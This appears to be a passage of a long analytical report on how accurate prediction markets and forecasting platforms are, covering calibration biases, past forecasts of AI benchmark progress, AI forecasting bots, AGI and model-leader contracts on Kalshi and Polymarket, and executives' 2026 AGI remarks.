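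Prices became more accurate as the close approached, but the favourite-longshot bias was present on each of those days. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. A large percentage loss can come from a small error in the probability. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average, even though the price is only two percentage points too high.

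Traders give up little interest over ten days, so Bürgi and colleagues instead explain the bias with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but heavier trading didn't remove it, and the other four fifths all had about the same bias. The bias may be weakening over time, since it was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024.

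### Calibration by subject and horizon

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, covered longer waits with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le summarised calibration with a slope, *b*. If prices have no general tilt towards Yes or No, then

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^b.

A slope of 1 means prices are calibrated, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50%. For example, a price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With a slope of 1.83, the true odds are 4.7, or a probability of about 82%. The last column of this table applies the formula to a 15-cent contract with more than a month to run.

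| Subject on Kalshi | Slope, 1–2 days before close | Slope, 1 week to 1 month | Slope, over 1 month | Probability implied by 15 cents, over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 5% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 5% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 9% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 9% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 11% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 16% |

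In most subjects, prices were closer to 50% than they should have been when the outcome was more than a month away. This fits Page and Clemen's result from another exchange almost two decades earlier. But the data group five weeks and three years together as "over one month", so the slopes don't show how the bias grows after the first month.

The results for politics also call for some caution. Le found much larger errors in politics than in any other subject, while Bürgi and colleagues found only a fairly weak favourite-longshot pattern there, which could be due to chance. Bürgi and colleagues used one price per contract per day, whereas Le's main figures give more weight to contracts with more trading, so a few huge markets can strongly affect them. Contracts on Donald Trump winning in 2024 had traded near 60 cents, so his victory made a great many trades look underpriced, but they all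 depended on one election.

These slopes probably shouldn't be used to correct an AGI price, because Le's model predicted calibration poorly for a subject left out of the data, and AI was not one of the six subjects. The average long-horizon slope of 1.32 would turn Kalshi's price of 71 cents for an announcement before 2030 into a probability of 77%, and the political slope would turn it into 82%.

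*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. If people buy Yes on AGI because it is the more exciting side, this contract's price of 71 cents is too high, while the favourite-longshot bias would make it too low. At 15 cents, both biases make the price too high, so there is a better case for marking down a cheap AGI contract than for marking up an expensive one.

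### Polymarket and the problem of related contracts

How researchers group contracts can even change the sign of the result. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what buyers would have earned by holding their contracts until settlement.

| How they averaged the returns | Contracts below 10 cents | Contracts at 90 cents or more |
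|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every event counts equally, with its contracts pooled | +4.1% | Positive |

The first figure for cheap contracts is large, but its margin of error includes zero. The result reverses in the last row because cheap contracts did worse in events that listed many of them, such as an election with a long list of candidates, and counting contracts equally gives those events most of the weight. By subject, cheap contracts lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports, and in technology the result depended on the method.

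AGI contracts raise the same problem because Kalshi lists several deadlines for one announcement. If a company announces AGI in 2027, the contracts with deadlines in 2028, 2029 and 2030 all pay, and a researcher who counts them as three successes is counting one event three times.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked at events in which Polymarket lets traders share collateral between contracts, so that selling a longshot ties up less cash. Losses on longshots were no smaller there. Like the Kalshi result, this suggests that the cost of locking up money doesn't explain the whole bias. A good part of the bias may therefore remain even when positions earn interest.

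People can also misprice combinations of events. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) compared the prices of Kalshi's parlays, which pay only if every bet in them wins, with the prices of the separate bets. When the bets were on different games, the parlay usually cost more than the separate prices multiplied together. Metaculus' question on the "first general AI system" also combines several conditions, but its four tests are related, unlike separate football games.

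### The 2024 election

Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, analysed more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the US campaign, when trading was very heavy. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, an older and smaller exchange, did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

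These percentages don't allow a fair ranking of the exchanges, because each exchange listed different questions. They also don't measure calibration, since even when contracts at 60 cents are perfectly priced, the favored outcome happens only 60% of the time.

More worryingly, prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges. Opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the last two weeks before the election, when traders had the most money and attention on these markets and almost no time left to wait for the result. Clinton and Huang also found that daily price changes were weakly related across markets, or tended to reverse the next day. They conclude that traders often reacted to the market itself as well as to political news. Since traders didn't align the prices of identical election contracts, a gap of several cents between exchanges is unsurprising for an AGI contract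 with a few thousand dollars behind it.

Older election results are more favourable to markets. According to Maresca, a comparison of the Iowa markets with 964 polls found the market closer to the final result 74% of the time, and its advantage held more than 100 days before the election. But those polls covered only five presidential elections. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that FiveThirtyEight's statistical model scored better than Manifold, Polymarket and PredictIt in the 2022 midterms.

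### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus and Manifold each publish charts of their own calibration. Both calculate these from settled questions and leave out any that they or their users have cancelled. Leaving these out matters for AGI because a poorly defined question is more likely to be cancelled than one about an election. A chart for yes-or-no questions also can't show whether Metaculus's date curves are too narrow or too wide.

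In the magazine Asterisk (2026), Metaculus' former chief technology officer describes the platform's record as thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years. He knows the data well but isn't an independent judge. He also has a commercial interest in how the exchanges compare, because he now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts.

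Questions with distant deadlines can also make accurate forecasts look wrong, because they can settle Yes early but can't settle No until the deadline. For example, a platform might open 100 questions in 2025 on whether something will happen before 2040, each with a true probability of 30%. If the events are spread evenly over the period, about ten questions will have settled Yes by 2030, and none will have settled No. A chart of the questions settled by then would show that events forecast at 30% happened every time, even though the forecasts were right. To avoid this, the platform has to leave each question out of the chart until its deadline has passed, even if the event happens early.

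Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could calculate returns only for Polymarket markets that had settled by March 2026. A trade from that month was included only if its market settled within weeks, so their recent data lean towards short contracts.

### Real money, play money and scored forecasts

The fair way to compare platforms is to give them the same questions. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared forecasts for 208 American football games and found that a play-money exchange predicted them about as accurately as a real-money one. However, football has plenty of public statistics and enthusiastic fans, and every game settles within days.

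*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) describes a larger test, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. They were randomly assigned either to a market or to a group that reported probabilities and received Brier scores. The traders competed for rank rather than cash. Market prices beat the simple average of the reported probabilities. But forecasts from teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the combined probability further from 50%. The advantage was largest early in long questions. That is encouraging for Metaculus' AGI forecasts, but Metaculus' community prediction doesn't weight people by their records, and the tournament's questions ran for months rather than decades.

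There is much less evidence about the current platforms. The Asterisk article examined 5,703 settled markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that it rated as useful, but too few of their questions also appeared on Manifold and Metaculus for a proper comparison. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. There was no significant relationship among shorter ones. More trading might therefore make AGI contracts more accurate, though busier markets may also be on subjects that are easier to forecast.

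A single outcome is very weak evidence of which market is more accurate. Just before the 2024 election, Metaculus and Manifold gave Trump about a 50% chance of winning, while real-money markets such as Polymarket gave him about 60%. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* calculates how much his victory should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that Metaculus had the better number, which is odds of 9 to 1. Trump's win was 1.2 times as likely if Polymarket was right (0.6/0.5), so the odds should fall to 7.5 to 1, which leaves the reader 88% sure that Metaculus was right.

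### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete on Metaculus and trade on the exchanges. Most pair a language model with a program that makes it search for evidence, split up the research and check its reasoning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, as of May 2026 models without such a program were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus' community prediction but were well behind its professional forecasters.

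Specialised systems do better, and Metaculus estimated that the program they add to the underlying models is worth about nine months of model progress. On that basis, Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best systems score about 31 points on Metaculus' scale in July 2026, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and predicts that the gap will close in about six months. The 31-point score is an extrapolation rather than a test result, and the nine-month estimate behind it was about nine months old.

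Direct contests between people and AIs have been close. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, Preseen's entry was 40th, and only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, so luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Preseen's bot beat every human in another Metaculus tournament, on financial questions.

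The trading results are more impressive, but the companies reported them themselves. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and similar systems had begun to compete with it.

If these profits are real and not luck, they came from prices that were wrong, and the AI's trades should have pushed those prices in the right direction. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on the exchanges as a whole. In the Asterisk data, useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and then stopped improving, so AI traders haven't produced an obvious gain there. They may have concentrated on sports and other fast markets, which that sample mostly leaves out.

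Like other skilled traders, an AI can probably earn more from a series of short markets than from one AGI contract. It also may not be good at forecasting the distant future. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three may have relied on the same evidence.

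### How many settled questions calibration needs

Suppose a platform says 10% and the true rate for such questions is 20%. That is a serious error, but a few dozen outcomes can easily hide it. The usual test allows a 5% risk of rejecting a platform that is in fact calibrated. To have an 80% chance of detecting the error, it needs roughly this many independent settled questions:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / (0.20 − 0.10)]² ≈ 85.

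The two square roots measure how much luck affects a single outcome under each rate. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Of 85 questions, 8 or 9 would resolve Yes on average if the platform is calibrated, compared with 17 if the true rate is 20%. Smaller errors take many more questions to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

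| Stated probability | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 85 |
| 10% | 15% | About 315 |
| 15% | 9% | About 245 |
| 20% | 15.3% | About 535 |

The third row shows the error that Le's average long-horizon slope implies for a 15-cent contract. The last row shows the error Page and Clemen measured at 20 cents, though they had only 597 independent groups across all prices. Their evidence that prices lean towards 50% is stronger than their evidence for any single figure, because it uses the whole range of prices.

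Related questions reduce the evidence further. If questions come in sets of five and the outcomes within a set have a correlation of 0.5, each set is worth about 1.7 independent questions, so 255 questions are needed instead of 85. The exchange data contain millions of trades, but many depend on the same event. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error grew by a factor of about 50.

None of these large exchange studies includes a market that lasted five years or more. Page and Clemen's longest market ran for 649 days. Le's Kalshi data cover four and a half years, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data cover less than three and a half. Manifold is not yet five years old. Kalshi opened in July 2021, so only a contract from its first few months could have lasted five years. Metaculus is old enough to have settled some questions after five years, but testing its 10% forecasts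 over that period would require about 85 independent questions with forecasts near 10% five years before their outcome.

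## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Metaculus alone had resolved more than 150 questions about AI by 2023, and contests and surveys have added others since. Forecasters usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, by a huge margin in 2022 and by much less in 2025. There is weaker evidence that they overestimated the chance that somebody would do a particular thing by a deadline.

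### The maths surprise of 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition maths problems without multiple-choice answers. The best system solved 6.9% of them when the forecasting contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exams that also appear in Metaculus' question on the "first general AI system", they expected 57.1% and the best system got about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecast. Progress was a little faster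 than expected on a video benchmark and a little slower on recognising images altered to fool the AI.

Timing and the limits of Hypermind's interface partly excuse the forecasters. The 50.3% result came out on June 30 itself, so the same forecast would have looked much better if the developers had published a day later. The interface limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider curve would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

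Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and an interest in AI, who used software without this limit. The 50.3% that an AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, and the interface can't explain their low forecast.

Forecasters did much better the next year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023, including Steinhardt's own. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly lower than he had expected, and the best MMLU score was slightly higher. The Metaculus forecasts were similar to his and a little more accurate. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was good, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range it had forecast.

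People who missed the 2022 jump kept underestimating AI progress. In another tournament that year, superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that an AI would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. An AI had already reached 50%, but most of the superforecasters seem not to have noticed. After a second round, they raised their estimates a lot. The tournament's AI experts had not made this mistake, perhaps because they heard about the result in time.

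Even a forecast about a maths test needs careful resolution criteria. A reader of Steinhardt's post reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3% on MATH shortly after the 2023 deadline. Someone pointed out in reply that the original question didn't allow calculators, because a program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Whether code was allowed changed the score by about 15 percentage points, more than many of the forecasting errors.

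### The 2022 tournament

That other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, its organisers scored the 38 questions that had settled. Four were about AI benchmarks or competitions, and this is how much probability each group gave to what happened:

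| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had earned that title mostly on geopolitical questions, and their advantage didn't carry over to AI. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

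Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air than the world had in 2024.

The rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four AI results, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. They are still evidence that forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI, but weak evidence about how large the bias was.

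### The LEAP panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. Asking the same people repeatedly lets the institute see who changes their mind and, once questions settle, who was right.

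Most of the LEAP questions have not settled, but one has an early result. In late 2025, the median expert forecast was that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The question will settle on the highest score, so the answer can't be below 33%.

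The experts were clearly too cautious, but the size of their error is less certain than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by about three.

A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If five equally good models tried and their results were independent, at least one would solve five or more 22% of the time. Questions about record scores therefore favor high forecasts, because a record depends on luck as well as ability.

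AI models nearly reached another set of year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added a model with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. That was above the public's forecast and less than half an hour short of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

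The wording of LEAP's questions may influence some of the answers. In one question, panelists had to choose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario was more optimistic than the forecast of an optimistic Wall Street analyst, who expected robots to be able to do household chores around 2035. A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would have had no good option. This criticism doesn't apply to questions that ask for a number, such as the two above.

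### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely predicted 2025 benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of the year. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath came from o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released. The survey's organisers updated its reference scores several weeks after it opened, so some respondents probably worked from lower figures.

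| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, with human experts at 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
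| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The RE-Bench result may understate what AI could do, because it comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested two newer models. None of these forecasts missed by as much as the 2022 forecast for MATH.

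The largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave a starting figure that was already out of date. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, because all three would happen 12% of the time if the forecasts were exactly right and the outcomes were independent. These questions resemble AGI announcement contracts because both depend on how a company describes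 its own models. Some respondents wrongly expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report bad news about itself. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

These 421 people weren't typical. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. If people with such high expectations were roughly right about benchmarks, a more typical group's forecasts would probably have been too low. A year later, LEAP's experts did forecast too low on LiveCodeBench Pro.

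### The record on Metaculus

Metaculus reviewed its own AI record in 2023. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207, only modestly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. The margin may be small because the questions were hard. In a simulation where every forecast was perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

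The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by turning each forecast curve into many yes-or-no forecasts (is the answer below 10, below 11, and so on) and averaging their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, while a flat curve over the whole range scored 0.172.

These scores average over each question's lifetime, including the last days, when the answer can be almost obvious. Forecasts made well in advance were worse. A year before settlement, the community prediction averaged 0.254 on 13 yes-or-no AI questions, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The Metaculus Prediction, a now-retired figure that took forecasters' track records into account, averaged 0.107 on the same questions. The gap is large, but 13 questions are too few to prove much.

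Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that had paid Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, provides the most useful breakdown of accuracy by subject. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had settled. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no clear bias overall.

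This could mean that AI was getting better at tests faster than it was affecting the world. Open Philanthropy's analyst was not convinced, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI progress. Several were about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, many of which simulate physics and don't train AI. Most of the questions also settled before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT, so this pattern may not hold now, and the 2025 revenue figures don't fit it.

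### When Yes was too high

In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) looked at 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development in AI would happen by a certain date. He took the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. These probabilities add up to about 17.5, which is the number of developments forecasters expected, but only 11 happened.

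If the questions were independent and the forecasts right, a result of 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. But AI developments tend to happen together, so this result could easily be more likely, and Dillon calls the evidence weak. The questions were also short-term, with a median length of 77 days.

Some developments didn't happen for reasons unrelated to what AI could do. In one case, nobody seemed to have tried to beat the benchmark. In another, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required its developers to submit the work to a journal, and they hadn't. Forecasters who think only about whether AI is good enough will give such questions too high a probability. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test in Metaculus' question on "weakly general AI" creates the same problem.

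The forecasters' overconfidence was clearer on questions that asked for a number. If their forecasts had been calibrated, half the answers should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but only 2 of 16 did. Eight answers suggested faster or riskier progress than expected, and eight suggested slower or safer progress. A probability distribution for the date of AGI could also be too narrow, even if its median were right.

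Only one kind of AGI contract has settled so far. A Polymarket contract would pay if OpenAI announced by the end of 2025 that it had created AGI. OpenAI made no such announcement, so the contract resolved to No. It had about 1,000 traders and $358,000 in trading volume, according to Struct.

The latest trades in Struct's list were at a tenth of a cent for Yes. In one of them, a trader sold about 1,750 No shares at 99.9 cents, giving up $1.75 to be paid before settlement. Others spent a cent or two in total on Yes shares. Prices this close to the deadline can't show how well traders had judged the chance of an announcement, because by then almost everyone could see that it wasn't coming.

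Anyone who bought Yes and held it lost their whole stake, but as with the 2024 election, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether the market's probability was accurate. A No result was 99% likely if the chance of an announcement was 1%, and still 90% likely if the chance was 10%, a ratio of only 1.1. Traders didn't lower their expectations much. Polymarket's contract for 2026 stood at 16% on April 27, according to Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026).

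### Who has the best model this month

A leader contract pays if a named company has the top-ranked AI model on a stated date. These contracts usually rely on Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into a score for each model. In a standard rating system of this kind, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win this share of votes against it:

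1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the votes, but the contract pays a dollar for the leading company and nothing for the runner-up.

To settle a contract, the exchange checks the ranking at a fixed time on the settlement date and pays the people who bet on the company with the highest score. The rules have to cover ties. Polymarket's 2025 contracts broke them by alphabetical order of company name, which favoured Anthropic over Google, and Google over OpenAI and xAI. The rules also have to specify which ranking counts, because Arena publishes one with "style control" and one without. Style control adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers, since voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists.

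The choice of ranking decided the contract for August 2025. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, traders favoured OpenAI to lead at the end of the month. GPT-5 went straight to the top of Arena's default ranking, which used style control, but the contract used the ranking without style control, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still ahead. Soon after the scores came out, OpenAI's price fell sharply and Google became the favourite. Google won, so traders had favoured the wrong company with 24 days to go. OpenAI's price fell partly because of which ranking the contract used, so people who read the fall as a judgment on GPT-5 were mistaken.

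Leader contracts become much easier to price as the settlement date approaches. Suppose a new company takes the lead every 60 days on average, at random times. Today's leader then has a 98% chance of keeping the lead for a day, 89% for a week and 61% for a month. Someone who looks up the current leader the day before settlement will almost always be right. Prices a month ahead are a better test of skill, because traders have to predict which companies will release new models and how much voters will like them.

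### Release dates and people who know them

Release-date contracts pay if a company releases a particular model by a set date. They attract much more money than AGI contracts. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. The rules have to define a release, because a company may offer a model first to a few chosen customers, then to subscribers, and weeks later to everyone else. Two contracts on the same model can therefore settle differently if their definitions differ.

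The company chooses the release date, so some of its employees know it in advance. According to The Information, companies are rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Exchanges can also have their own rules. For example, Kalshi's AGI contract bans trading on material non-public information.

Inside knowledge came up in the benchmark contests too. A forecaster who entered both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament commented on Steinhardt's post that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. One reader replied that he should have used what he knew, since the purpose of a prediction market is to be accurate. Another disagreed, arguing that someone who learns a secret under a confidentiality agreement owes it to the company to keep it, even if using it would make the market more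 accurate.

Insiders make prices more accurate. Suppose a contract has a fair price of 50 cents, one order in ten comes from somebody who knows the outcome, and the others are equally likely to buy or sell. Then 55% of orders will be to buy if the outcome will be Yes, but only 45% if it will be No, so each purchase is weak evidence for Yes. Once purchases outnumber sales by five, the probability of Yes has risen to 73%, and everyone who looks at the price can benefit from what the insiders know.

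People who trade with insiders lose money to them. Someone who offers to sell Yes at 50 cents will lose on average, because buyers are more likely to appear when the outcome is going to be Yes. If one order in ten comes from an insider, she has to ask for 55 cents to break even, and she can't offer more than 45 cents to buy. If two in ten do, the prices have to be 60 and 40. An ordinary trader who thinks the event has a 57% chance would buy at 55 cents but not at 60. If enough traders like him leave, insiders make up a larger share of the remaining orders, and the gap between the buying and selling prices has to widen again.

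Insiders can improve forecasts of AGI much less than forecasts of release dates. Employees may know a few weeks ahead that their company will announce AGI, and their trades could push up the price of a contract that is about to settle. But nobody can have inside knowledge of a 2030 announcement that no one has planned. A good record on release dates may therefore come partly from information that doesn't exist for distant AGI questions.

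### From short questions to AGI dates

The organisers of the 2022 tournament compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100, including risks from AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. People often treat success on short questions as a reason to trust forecasts of AGI, and one way to test this is to check whether accurate short-term forecasters agree about the long term.

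Short-term skill could still be useful for long-term questions despite this result. The experts and superforecasters had very similar scores on the 38 settled questions, and a real relationship is hard to detect when people differ little in measured skill. The organisers also studied estimates of catastrophe, not AGI dates. But given this result, nobody can use the tournament to choose between an optimist and a pessimist.

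In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Benchmark questions may never settle this disagreement, because people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree on what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that an AI with excellent scores would be unable to do a lot of what people do at work. If scores then rose as both men predicted, neither would have a reason to change his date.

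A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on two judgements: how fast benchmark scores will rise and how high they must be before a system counts as AGI. The benchmark questions that have resolved test only the first. Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question also depends mostly on the first, because its rules list the tests and the required scores. Evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is therefore more relevant to that question than to Kalshi's contracts, which depend on a company using the term "AGI". That evidence is also less relevant to the Metaculus question that requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, because none of the resolved benchmark questions involved a robot.

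A small error about the speed of AI progress also produces a larger forecasting error over time. Suppose the length of task an AI can handle doubles every four months, but a forecaster thinks it doubles every six. The true figure is only 1.4 times her forecast after half a year, but 16 times her forecast after four years. If AGI needed ten more doublings, she would expect it in five years, but it would arrive in three years and four months.

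Open Philanthropy found no clear loss of accuracy on Metaculus between questions that settled within a year of closing and those that took about two years. This is mildly reassuring, but many AGI forecasts cover much longer periods. Benchmarks rarely last long enough to test forecasts over five or ten years. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. When researchers replace or revise a test, the old and new scores may not be comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that benchmark versions didn't always keep the same scale and that many of the repeated measurements came from a few sources.

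Whether to move an AGI forecast earlier to correct for past underestimates depends on who made it. Forecasters have often underestimated AI's benchmark scores, but they have since seen the results, so moving their AGI dates earlier may correct for the same bias twice. The Metaculus forecasts were good a year after the MATH surprise, and by 2025 the AI Digest respondents were nearly right on several tests. However, the bias persists among LEAP's experts.

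The next questions from the 2022 tournament settle in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%).

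## How AGI contracts reacted when executives declared AGI in 2026

In 2026 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and then the president of OpenAI said that AGI had more or less arrived, while contracts on that kind of statement were trading. An event study, the usual way to measure how traders respond to news, compares the price just before the news with the price just after, and attributes the difference to the news if nothing else important happened in between. This works well for shares that trade every second. AGI contracts trade so rarely, and their dated prices are so far apart in time, that the method gives only a rough estimate for one of the two episodes and can't be used for the other.

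### Huang's remark in March

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," according to Keegan's *Jensen Huang*.

Huang then narrowed the claim a lot. Fridman had described a billion-dollar company without specifying how long it had to last. Huang imagined Claude, Anthropic's model, creating a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents and that went out of business soon afterwards. An AI that gets lucky once with an app falls far short of what most people mean by AGI, and Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) used the remark to show how little agreement there is about the term.

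Huang's remark couldn't settle a contract on OpenAI, because he doesn't speak for OpenAI. It came closer to meeting the terms of Kalshi's any-company contract, since Nvidia is a company and "achieved" is one of the verbs the rules accept. But "we" most naturally means the AI industry, since Nvidia didn't build Claude, and an answer on a podcast is hardly an official announcement. Kalshi seems not to have counted the remark, since the Solflare listing shows the contracts still trading at 64 to 73 cents in June.

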